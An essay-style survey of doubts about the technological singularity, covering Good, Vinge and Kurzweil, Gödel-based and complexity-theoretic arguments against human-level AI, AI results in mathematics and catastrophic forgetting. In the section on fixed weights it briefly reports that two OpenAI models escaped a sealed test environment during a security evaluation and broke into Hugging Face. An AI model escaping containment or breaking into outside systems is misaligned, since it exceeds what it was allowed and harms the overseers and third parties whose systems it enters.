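# Doubts about the technical feasibility of a human–software singularity

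## What a human–software singularity is and what it would require

A human–software singularity is a supposed point after which people could no longer separate human intelligence from software intelligence. The term is not standard. Writers usually call it the technological singularity, or just the singularity, and they use the word for two ideas that have little in common technically. In the first, software comes to equal the human mind and then improves itself beyond it, in cycles too fast for people to follow. In the second, people merge with machines, either through devices that connect human minds to software so closely that the two work as one, or by having human minds themselves run as software.

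Public argument often confuses uploading a mind with building software that writes better software. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, complains that the current excitement relies on a deliberate confusion with what he calls the "human singularity idea", the uploading of consciousness from biology to silicon. He dismisses uploading as gibberish for now and thinks human-level AI is only somewhat less far-fetched. Deliberate or not, the confusion obscures the technical question, because an obstacle to uploading a mind may not be an obstacle to self-improving software.

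### From Good to Kurzweil

The self-improvement reading goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought someone would probably build the machine before the end of the twentieth century. His argument requires machines to design successors, but not to alter themselves while they work. It also leaves open how much better each successor would be and how long it would take to build. Growth models of self-improvement are attempts to represent these quantities and work out whether the improvement would be explosive.

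Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the term and broadened the idea. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that their users could fairly be called superhumanly intelligent, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Vinge defined the singularity as the point at which existing models of the world stop working because an intelligence above the human level is driving progress. He insisted that such intelligence was essential, because he thought that without it the world would get a glut of technical riches and never properly absorb them. He said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

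Vinge also wrote at length about enhancing human intelligence, which he called intelligence amplification. He judged it very likely an easier route than pure AI, because it builds on a working mind in which the hardest development problems are already solved. Even in 1993, he guessed, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test. Later accounts tend to leave out intelligence amplification. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), credit Vinge with a "precise" definition in which machine intelligence exceeds ours and begins improving itself, which is a fair summary of one of his routes.

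The inventor Ray Kurzweil considers the merger of humans and machines central to the singularity. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he based his forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. It holds that the products of each stage of a technology help to make the next, so computing power per dollar grows exponentially, with new kinds of hardware taking over as old ones level off. He estimated that the human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2020. Extrapolating from this trend, he predicted human-level AI in 2029 and, in 2045, a singularity in which human and machine intelligence merge. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps both dates, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax. In it, he predicts brain interfaces in the 2030s, along with tiny robots that would enter the brain through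 its capillaries, and digital copies of particular people even sooner.

Good, Vinge and Kurzweil were describing different events. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, pointed out in 2007 that the usual definitions of the singularity conflict. Kurzweil extends today's trends smoothly past the arrival of superhuman machines, which is hard to reconcile with Good's sudden upswing, and harder still with Vinge's claim that prediction fails at that point.

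### The four steps

Between them the two readings need four things to happen.

1. Software matches the human mind, in the sense that it can do any intellectual task a capable person can do. This is human-level AI.
2. Software improves itself at a growing rate. AI systems help to build better AI systems, which help to build still better ones (recursive self-improvement), and the gains come faster with each round.
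3. Devices connect brains to software, closely enough that person and program work as one.
4. Minds run as software: a computer simulates a particular brain in enough detail to behave as that brain would.

Self-improvement requires only the first two, and either of these could happen without the other. Software might match people at everything and still advance AI no faster than a larger staff of good researchers would, if new ideas get harder to find as quickly as the workforce grows. Or it might speed up AI research without matching people at everything, since that research requires mathematics, programming and experiment but not the ability to drive a car. Good defines his machine as better than people at everything, but his argument relies only on its ability to design better machines.

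Merging humans with software requires either connecting brains to computers or simulating brains. The kind of connection Vinge had in mind does not require human-level AI, because the person supplies the abilities the software lacks. Kurzweil's version does, because he expects the artificial part of the mind to surpass the biological part.

So a doubt about one step does not necessarily apply to the others. AI research can accelerate even if electrodes never carry more than a little information into the cortex, and surgeons can go on improving implants even if AI research stalls. The one exception is that a simulated brain that behaved as the original did would itself be software that matches a human mind, so proving the first step impossible would also rule out the fourth. The reverse does not hold, because software of a quite different design could still match a human mind even if nobody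 ever manages to copy a brain.

In the University of Sydney article, Riemer and Peter object to the first step. They argue that humans and machines can't be placed on a single scale of intelligence, because AI already far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. This counts against loose talk of machines "surpassing" us, but much less against a task-by-task definition, which needs no common scale and depends only on whether machines can ever do everything people can.

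### Language models, training and agents

Most of the current argument concerns one kind of software, the large language model. It is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

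Training sets the network's weights. A program feeds the network passages of existing text and compares each prediction with the token that came next. If the network gave that token the probability *p*, the error is −log *p*, which is zero when the right token was predicted with certainty and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this across trillions of tokens. Further training, on example answers and on tasks whose results a person or a program can score, turns the text predictor into a system that answers questions and carries out work.

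All this takes compute, the processing power that developers use to train AI systems, run them and test new ideas. A common rule of thumb is that training requires about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and tens of thousands of specialised chips to finish in a reasonable time.

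An AI agent is a language model that an ordinary program runs in a loop. The program gives the model a goal, a list of available tools and a record of events so far. If the text the model produces contains a command, such as a search or a piece of code, the program executes it, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, until the task is finished or the budget runs out. The goal and the record, which serves as the agent's memory of the work, are stored outside the model, so the program has to supply them again on every call.

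A model's weights normally stay fixed after training. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment during a security evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Riemer and Peter observe that the models were unchanged afterwards and had learned nothing from the exploit. They conclude that today's AI cannot make itself smarter. They grant that models generate training data, tune prompts and write the code around them, but people start every round of this work.

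This is a good argument against a machine that rewrites itself as it works. It is weaker against Good's machine, which designs a successor, because a model with frozen weights could do that if it were a good enough engineer. The point that people start every round still holds, but its importance depends on what share of the work they still do.

### The claims of 2026

Several heads of AI companies said in 2026 that the singularity had begun or nearly begun. Elon Musk made a claim like this in January, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*, and again in the summer, when he cited AI systems that had hacked outside networks and solved open problems in mathematics. In May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind closed Google's developer conference by saying that humanity stands in the "foothills of the singularity". Sam Altman of OpenAI went further in July, saying, "We're now, like,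 in the singularity."

Hassabis explained himself the same day. In Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, he says that in his interpretation the term "means the era that we're in". La Gaceta's *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis, el Premio Nobel de Google* reports that he thinks full artificial general intelligence (roughly, human-level AI) is only a few years away, and that he expects very fast incremental improvement rather than a particular day on which the world wakes up to a superintelligence. He agrees with Vinge that nobody can say with certainty what comes after. But the era he describes has already begun, and the decisive machine does not yet exist, so he is describing the run-up to Vinge's singularity.

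Altman's meaning is less clear. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explains his claim as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself, but it quotes no remarks from him about self-improvement. According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he described progress along an exponential curve with no identifiable tipping point, much as he had a year earlier in his essay *The Gentle Singularity*. "Singularity" is an odd name for this, because no year on an exponential curve is special. A quantity that doubles every year is always twice last year's value and half next year's. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, makes the same point in the Live Science article: from anywhere on such a curve, it looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind, so feeling that we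 have reached a critical point is no evidence that we have.

The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports a partial defence of Altman by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Someone who falls into a large black hole notices nothing on crossing the event horizon, though they cannot go back, and Bostrom suggests the singularity might be similar. Even if he is right, the comparison only answers the objection that life goes on as before, and is not evidence that the crossing has happened.

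Musk's latest claim is the closest to Vinge. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had worked out the proof with the company's model Claude. Two days later Musk wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity", as quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived'*. As El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes, he named no model and offered no specific evidence, though he was replying to a post about the Riemann hypothesis and had praised the proof the day before.

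The proof is not in doubt. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every inference. Dozens of people compiled the code and several independent checkers passed it, after which the maintainers of Lean's mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof in the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Their certificate does not cover how Alpöge and Claude divided the work, which is what matters for the singularity. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) argues that a threshold has "clearly been crossed" but that this is not yet a post-human singularity, since researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and have to interpret the results.

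Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered Musk with a different argument. In NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), he points out that no car yet drives itself in all conditions, although developers have billions of hours of driving data and most seventeen-year-olds learn to drive in twenty hours. Other users replied that a seventeen-year-old has seventeen years of prior training, and that driverless taxis already carry passengers. The first reply is fair about the arithmetic, but I would say the comparison still favours the teenager by a wide margin. The example bears on whether software matches the whole human mind, but has little bearing on whether software can speed up AI research. None of these claims, including Musk's, concerns merging humans with software.

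### How strong a doubt is

Doubts about any of the four steps can vary in strength. The mildest is that the step is unlikely on the scale or by the date its advocates give. A stronger doubt is that present methods cannot achieve it, though others might. The strongest is that it is impossible in principle. Sceptics do not always say which they mean, and the same article can shift from one to another. For example, Riemer and Peter's point about fixed weights concerns present methods, while their point about the missing ladder would apply to any machine without a body and needs of its own.

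The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, doubts the predicted dates. He says in The Week that none of the executives has defined his terms, and that if later generations ever call a single moment the singularity, it will not fall in this decade. He does not rule out the next one. Disputes about scale are often also disputes about dates. Vinge recalls a 1992 workshop at which some participants put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while others suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, which would have left the hardware short by a factor of up to ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, the smaller gap closes in about fifteen years and the larger in about fifty. The larger gap would never close only if the doubling stopped, which Vinge said might happen if chips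 became too complex to design and nobody managed to automate the design work.

Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but he has a reservation about current methods. The systems they produce lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience, and retain what they learn, after the main training ends. Working with one is like having a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day. The doubt applies only while methods have this flaw. Even if it is correct about every existing system, somebody could find a fix within a year, or the flaw could persist through a long series of better models.

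Arguments from principle do not become outdated in that way. Vinge named two that were widely respected at the time, by the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, and conceded that if either was right the singularity might never come. If the claim is that software cannot perform a specific task, one program that performs it is enough to refute the argument. Otherwise, refuting the argument requires finding a faulty premise. Examples cannot refute the claim that software could perform any task but would understand nothing. That claim also does not rule out software that designs better software, though it would matter a great deal to anyone who hoped to go on living as a program.

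## Arguments that no software could match a human mind

A few writers have tried to show that no software could match a human mind, or that training on human behaviour could not produce such software. The best-known argument, Penrose's, comes from mathematical logic.

### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published a theorem about formal systems. A formal system consists of a language, axioms and rules for deriving further statements, all explicit enough that a machine could check any derivation. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

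Gödel gave every statement and derivation in such a system a code number. Claims about what a system F can prove then become claims about numbers, which F can express if it contains ordinary arithmetic. He used this to construct a statement G, the Gödel sentence of F, which amounts to "F has no proof of G". If F did prove G, a derivation of G would exist, and F could confirm this by calculation. F would then also prove that G has a proof, which is the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it has no proof of G, and since that is what G states, G is true.

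*Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) quotes Gödel's original theorem, which assumes more than consistency. The system must also never prove that some number has a property while disproving it for 0, 1, 2 and so on. Gödel needed this to show that F cannot prove the negation of G either. The argument about minds uses only the part above, for which consistency is enough.

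In 1961 the Oxford philosopher John Lucas turned the theorem into an argument against machine minds:

1. A machine is a "concrete instantiation of a formal system", in Lucas's words, which *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes.
2. If that system is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a true statement it cannot prove, namely its Gödel sentence.
3. A human mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the statement is true.
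4. So the mathematician can do something the machine cannot. The same goes for every machine, and therefore no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Giving the machine the missing statement as an extra axiom doesn't help, because the enlarged system has a Gödel sentence of its own.

The weak point is step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent. Most mathematicians are willing to assume this for textbook arithmetic, but Lucas's argument requires the mathematician to know it for the particular F that supposedly matches their own mind. A complete description of that system would be enormous, and it is hard to see how anyone could examine it and tell that it is consistent.

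The history of mathematics gives little support for the idea that she could instead know this just by knowing that her own reasoning is consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic on axioms that seemed evident to him, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction that followed from them. A mathematician who believes each theorem she has published, but is modest enough to believe that at least one of her papers probably contains a mistake, also holds beliefs that cannot all be true together.

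Lucas's argument is also circular. Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. So if the mind is such a system, any proof it found of its own consistency would show that it was inconsistent. Only someone who already rejects the idea that minds are machines therefore has reason to grant that people can prove themselves consistent. Lucas's defenders can reply that people may know they are consistent without a proof, and that everyone has to trust their own reasoning to reason at all. That seems right, but the theorem does not prevent a machine from having the same unproved trust in itself.

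Gödel believed that the mind is superior to machines, but unlike Lucas and Penrose, he did not claim that his theorem alone proved it. *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) recounts that he thought the theorem implied that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable, for people as well as machines. He allowed that the brain might be equivalent to a machine that cannot fully understand its own functioning.

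Penrose knew the objection to step 3 and tried to avoid it with a later argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). *Non-computability of human intelligence* (2018) restates a version of that argument for Turing machines, the standard idealised model of a computer. Suppose a mathematician is given the specification of a machine F and told that F produces exactly the mathematical statements she would assert. She takes this as a hypothesis. Let F′ be everything she would assert under it. Because she trusts her own reasoning, she concludes that F′ is sound, meaning that everything in it is true. F′ is therefore consistent, so its Gödel sentence is true. She has derived that sentence from the hypothesis, so it should belong to F′, but Gödel's theorem implies that it cannot. The hypothesis has led to a contradiction, so she concludes that she is not F.

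This is cleverer than Lucas's version, because she never has to inspect F for consistency. But the contradiction follows from assuming both that she is F and that her reasoning is sound, so she could give up the second assumption instead of the first. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) cites Peter Koellner in particular for the view that the argument probably has unresolvable logical problems even if one grants her soundness. One difficulty is that her claim "everything I can establish is true" applies to itself, and unrestricted claims about truth of this sort are known for producing paradoxes.

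*Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) notes that Penrose himself summarized his conclusion as the claim that mathematicians do not use a *knowably sound* procedure to ascertain mathematical truth. This is narrower than the version people usually repeat. It is compatible with mathematicians' brains running an unsound procedure, or a sound one that nobody can know is sound.

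Alan Turing had given essentially this reply before Lucas published. In a passage that *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009) quotes, he observed that the argument from Gödel's theorem depends on the machine never making errors, and added, "But this is not a requirement for intelligence." Large language models illustrate his point. The arithmetic inside such a model follows exact rules, and in that sense Lucas's first premise is true of it. But the model may assert something in one conversation and deny it in the next, so its assertions don't form a consistent system, and Gödel's theorem places no limit on them. *Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) adds that part of a mathematician's work is choosing which assumptions to start from. That work is fallible and follows no precise calculus, and according to the paper, there is no apparent reason why a machine couldn't do it as well.

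Even a sound version of the Gödel argument would rule out little. The only advantage it gives people is recognising the Gödel sentences of machines that otherwise match them. Nobody has ever done this, and for a program the size of a current language model, the sentence would be far too long for anyone to read. Human-level AI has to do only the intellectual tasks that capable people actually do, so it would not need this ability.

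### Minds as complex systems

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) restate an argument from their 2022 book. Their objection concerns what mathematics can describe and does not rely on Gödel. Both are materialists.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that human-level AI is impossible. They define a complex system as one that evolves, stays out of equilibrium, depends on its context and has no fixed space of possible states. In their view, the human organism and its natural and social surroundings form such a system, and intelligence is a product of the whole. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially and for limited purposes. Computers can only execute algorithms, which implement mathematical models, so no amount of computing power will reproduce behaviour for which there is no adequate model.

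The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic, roughly, if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average across players grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical player wins about as often as she loses, and a win and a loss together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a decline of about 5% a round. If every player starts with £100, the average after a hundred rounds is about £13,000, but a few lucky players hold nearly all the money and the typical player has about 50p.

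This matters for machine learning because developers hope that a model with a low average error on its training examples will also have a low error in use. The usual mathematical guarantee applies only if the training examples and the later cases come from the same fixed distribution. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human life never has such a distribution, because people keep creating new situations, so any sample of their past behaviour is an inadequate guide to what comes next.

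The gamble is non-ergodic, yet anyone can simulate it with a few lines of code, so non-ergodicity is no barrier to computation. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, where nobody knows the rules. They accept that a complex system's dynamics might be computable once known, but claim that nobody can obtain the equations and starting conditions. The impossibility therefore comes from a lack of models, and the argument works only if matching a mind requires a model of the mind.

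It's far from clear that the mind's complexity prevents software from matching it. Landgrebe and Smith count all organisms and all of inanimate nature as complex, so by their definition air is a complex system too. Engineers have only partial models of turbulence, yet aeroplanes fly, and they do so without reproducing the bird. Similarly, a chess program can beat every grandmaster without simulating how any of them thinks. A designer needs a mechanism that performs the task, and that mechanism may be much simpler than the system that first performed it.

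Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, compare machine emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, which emulates the weather only in part. The comparison is apt if the goal is to copy a particular mind. For human-level AI, the question is whether the omitted parts affect performance on the tasks, and the forecast is an awkward example here because a partial model of the weather is good enough to tell people whether to take an umbrella.

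Landgrebe and Smith argue that partial models will fail because intelligence requires the entire system to function. They cite neurological disease and intoxication, in which disturbing one part of the system impairs the person's thinking. But this is evidence about brains, and it doesn't follow that anything intelligent must be built like one.

Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and that this is what they mean by intelligence. Yet a brain does not contain a complete model of its surroundings and, like software, has learned only from the past. So by their own account, a physical system can deal with novelty without the kind of model they say is unobtainable. They would have to show that no program could work in a similar way. The lack of a statistical guarantee doesn't show this, because people have no such guarantee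 either.

Landgrebe and Smith make a stronger case against two quick arguments that software could match a human mind. The first relies on the universal approximation theorems, which prove that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as one likes. As Landgrebe and Smith point out, this result establishes that suitable weights exist but not that training would find them. The theorems also assume a fixed function to approximate. The second argument relies on the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, the physicist David Deutsch's conjecture that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If brains are such systems, a computer can simulate them. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is unproven, and that a simulation would need the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can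 measure.

They also say that an exact simulation of one brain would give only one trajectory and would not predict an open environment. This reply seems to concede too much, because a person's brain also follows only one trajectory and does not reliably predict an open environment. A program that did exactly what one capable person would do in every situation it met would have matched a human mind.

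### Whether learning human behaviour is intractable

Even if some program could match a human mind, there may be no feasible way to find it. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved this for any method that learns from examples of human behaviour. They grant for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation, but conclude that creating human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable" and that any system built in the next few decades will be a decoy.

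The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia. She can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution 𝒟 of pairs (*s*, *b*), where *s* is a situation and *b* something a person might do in it. Both are strings of zeros and ones, and *n* is the length of a situation. For each situation there is a set *Bₛ* of acceptable, human-like behaviours within the set *B* of all possible ones. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, such that

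Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

The fraction on the right is the success rate of someone choosing behaviours at random. The extra term ε(*n*) may be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of *n*. She only has to succeed with a probability that meets the same condition. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

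In complexity theory, a problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, the size of the input. For *n* = 100, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million, while one whose steps grow exponentially, as 2ⁿ, needs about 10³⁰. A machine performing a billion billion steps a second would need some 40,000 years to complete that many.

To show that Ingenia's problem is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues connect it to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies sample strings *x*, each with a label *y* that is 0 or 1, and promises that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no program of that length does appreciably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, given standard assumptions.

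If Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. She would run it on the problem's samples, treating each *x* as a situation and each *y* as a behaviour, then test the resulting program on fresh samples, and repeat the whole procedure several times. If the best of these programs clearly beats chance, a good predictor exists and the answer is the first case. Otherwise it is very probably the second. Hirahara's result rules out solving Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so the paper concludes that she cannot have such a method.

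Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in this reasoning. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce 𝒟 as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof 𝒟 can be any distribution that Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, provided a fast program can generate samples from it. A method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on those other distributions. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method learns *every* distribution of this kind. As Guerzhoy notes, computer scientists have long known that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn from examples.

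Because the proof does not depend on any fact about people, he can replace "human behaviour" throughout with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard image collection, and every step still holds. The proof would then show that learning to label those photographs is intractable, although neural networks have done it since 2012. It would even show that no program can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

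Intractability results of this sort concern the worst case. They show that no fast method handles every instance of a problem, but many instances may still be easy. To apply the theorem to human-level AI, one would have to show that human behaviour is among the hard cases. Van Rooij and colleagues do not show this, and there is some reason to doubt it, because human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players' moves obey the rules of chess, for example, and people's sentences mostly obey a grammar. The restriction to distributions that a fast program can sample does not help much, because it still admits labels from a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly work backwards from the result.

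Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because Ingenia, their hypothetical engineer, has better data than any real engineer and a lower standard to meet. Guerzhoy answers that they also may have made her task much harder by requiring her to be able to learn any possible distribution. A lower bound on her task therefore doesn't carry over to the real one.

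One might try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour includes cases that are hard to learn, since a person with pencil and paper can carry out almost any algorithm, including a cipher. Guerzhoy doubts that this would help. If the records include the intermediate steps on the paper, the learning problem may become easy. If they leave out the cipher's secret key, the problem becomes impossible, but no human observer could predict the output either, so a machine's failure would hardly count against it. A repair would also need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has, and would have to account for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. A method with the right bias can learn quickly from data on which a blind search would fail. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that the right bias for human-level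 AI does not exist or will not be found. His critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original proof.

The low standard itself raises a further difficulty. If a behaviour is a reply of fifty words, random choice would practically never produce one that a person might give, because almost every string of fifty words is gibberish. Language models produce such replies all the time, so they appear to beat chance by a vast margin. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that existing systems fail even this standard because their errors multiply as situations become more complex. But the theorem concerns what happens as *n* grows without limit. It does not establish how long a situation must be before learning becomes infeasible, and that length might be far beyond anything a person ever deals with.

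Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from natural history. Physical processes on Earth have already produced organisms that use language. If producing them were an intractable problem, then either the standard assumptions of complexity theory are false or something exponentially unlikely happened. This is evidence against the general claim that making minds is intractable. It is weaker evidence against the specific theorem, because evolution had billions of years and did not learn from recordings of human behaviour. Children are a closer comparison, since they learn to behave like people from a limited number of examples, with the help of whatever biases they inherit. So the learning problem is feasible for at least one kind of learner, and the remaining question is whether engineers can give a program biases that are as good. It would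 take experiments to find out whether present training methods come close to this.

### The evidence of AI mathematics

Mathematics seems a natural place to test these arguments, since Lucas and Penrose claimed that the mind surpasses machines there. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of problems at and beyond the level of advanced university mathematics from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the one problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes the best systems from one another.

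The first score is from the test's original 50 problems and the second is from a corrected set of 43, which Epoch AI published in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) as part of a revision that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. This difference makes the comparison less exact but doesn't change it much. Even if errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to answer correctly, a perfect solver would still have scored 58%, more than ten times the best result at the time.

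Landgrebe and Smith distrust benchmarks, with some justification. They cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a programming test on which leading systems had scored near 80%. The auditors examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Because a benchmark's answers exist before the test, they can leak into the training data. A flawed test does not show that the ability is missing, and Landgrebe and Smith do not claim the audits as proof of their thesis.

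Leaked answers cannot explain solutions to open problems, because nobody had the answers. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not made public, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). They include a result about where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros, and a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, for one special class of objects. Many of the manuscripts come with computer-checkable proofs in Lean. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI warned that the results without a formal proof could contain errors. Those deserve about as much confidence as any manuscript that no referee has read. Even a checked proof establishes only the formal statement, and someone still has to confirm that this is the theorem the manuscript announces. The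 proof of the Riemann hypothesis is better verified, because its certificate covers the statement too.

These results do not refute Lucas or Penrose. A proof in Lean is a derivation in a formal system, and neither of them denied that machines could find derivations. Their argument concerns truths that a machine's own formal system cannot prove, and a machine could settle every famous conjecture without proving its own Gödel sentence. The results do weaken the looser idea, often attached to the argument, that research mathematics requires insight no machine can imitate. If people have the ability that Lucas and Penrose describe, it now makes little visible difference to who can prove new theorems.

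The intractability proof is also still mathematically valid, but AI's success at finding proofs bears on how to interpret it. Deciding whether a statement has a proof below a given length is intractable in the worst case, on the same standard assumptions. Mathematicians, and now programs, find proofs anyway because the theorems that interest people are not the worst cases. The same may well be true of human behaviour.

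Landgrebe and Smith also made a prediction that is easier to check. They expect tests with fresh material, withheld from training and continually renewed, to show that machines cannot cope with sequences of text absent from their training data. A machine that correctly proves an open problem produces a long sequence of this kind, so the prediction, read literally, has failed. Landgrebe and Smith could reasonably reply that they meant open-ended human situations, and that mathematics was never the hard case because explicit rules settle everything in it. A program that searches for proofs can submit every attempt to a checker and discard the failures, both in training and in use. No comparable checker exists for most of what people do, such as calming an angry customer or judging whether a colleague is telling the truth.

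## Whether today's AI systems learn and generalise as people do

Logic and complexity theory don't seem to rule out software that matches a human mind, but today's software might fall short in ways that larger versions would not fix. *Insights from the Frontier* (Kinas, 2026) summarises eight interviews from January 2026 with AI company heads and prominent critics, and lists continual learning, long-horizon planning, models of the world and robustness as what is missing. Others add that training takes far more words than a child hears, and that models fail at problems unlike those they trained on. Researchers can measure most of these shortfalls, and some of the measurements have changed a great deal within the year.

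### Fixed weights

Riemer and Peter observed that the models which broke into Hugging Face were the same afterwards as before, and Bostrom compares such systems to a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day. Both remarks are about how developers run these systems. Only training changes a model's weights, and it normally ends before release. Millions of users then share identical copies, which stay the same however much they are used.

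In the University of Sydney article, Riemer and Peter say that a model gets smarter only if people select fresh data and train it again, which ties up tens of thousands of chips and uses a huge amount of electricity. That is true of a new flagship model, but a small update takes far fewer resources, since a developer can train an existing model on a few thousand extra examples within hours. The harder problem is the update's effect on the model's other abilities.

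A model with two weights, which predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, is enough to show why. On an old task both inputs are 1 and the correct answer is 2, which the weights (1, 1) produce. On a new task the inputs are 1 and 0 and the correct answer is 3. Training on the new task raises *w*₁ to 3 and leaves *w*₂ at 1, so the model now outputs 4 on the old task. The weights (3, −1) would give the correct answer on both tasks, but the error on the new example does not depend on *w*₂, so training on that example does not lower *w*₂ to −1.

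In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network to add one to a digit. When they then trained it to add two, it lost the first skill almost at once. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Large networks have the same problem, because each weight contributes to many abilities.

The obvious remedy is to mix old examples in with the new ones, which in the toy model would lead training to (3, −1). It works, but the developer has to keep the old data and pay to go through some of it again at every update. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a cheaper method in 2017. They trained on the new task while minimising

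*E*(*w*) + (λ/2) Σ *Fᵢ*(*wᵢ* − *wᵢ*\*)²,

where *E* is the error on the new task, *wᵢ*\* is the old value of weight *i*, and *Fᵢ* estimates how much the old tasks depend on that weight. The number λ sets how strongly the second term resists change. Weights that matter little to the old tasks can move freely, while the important ones stay near their old values. The drawback is that protecting more weights leaves fewer of them free to learn anything else.

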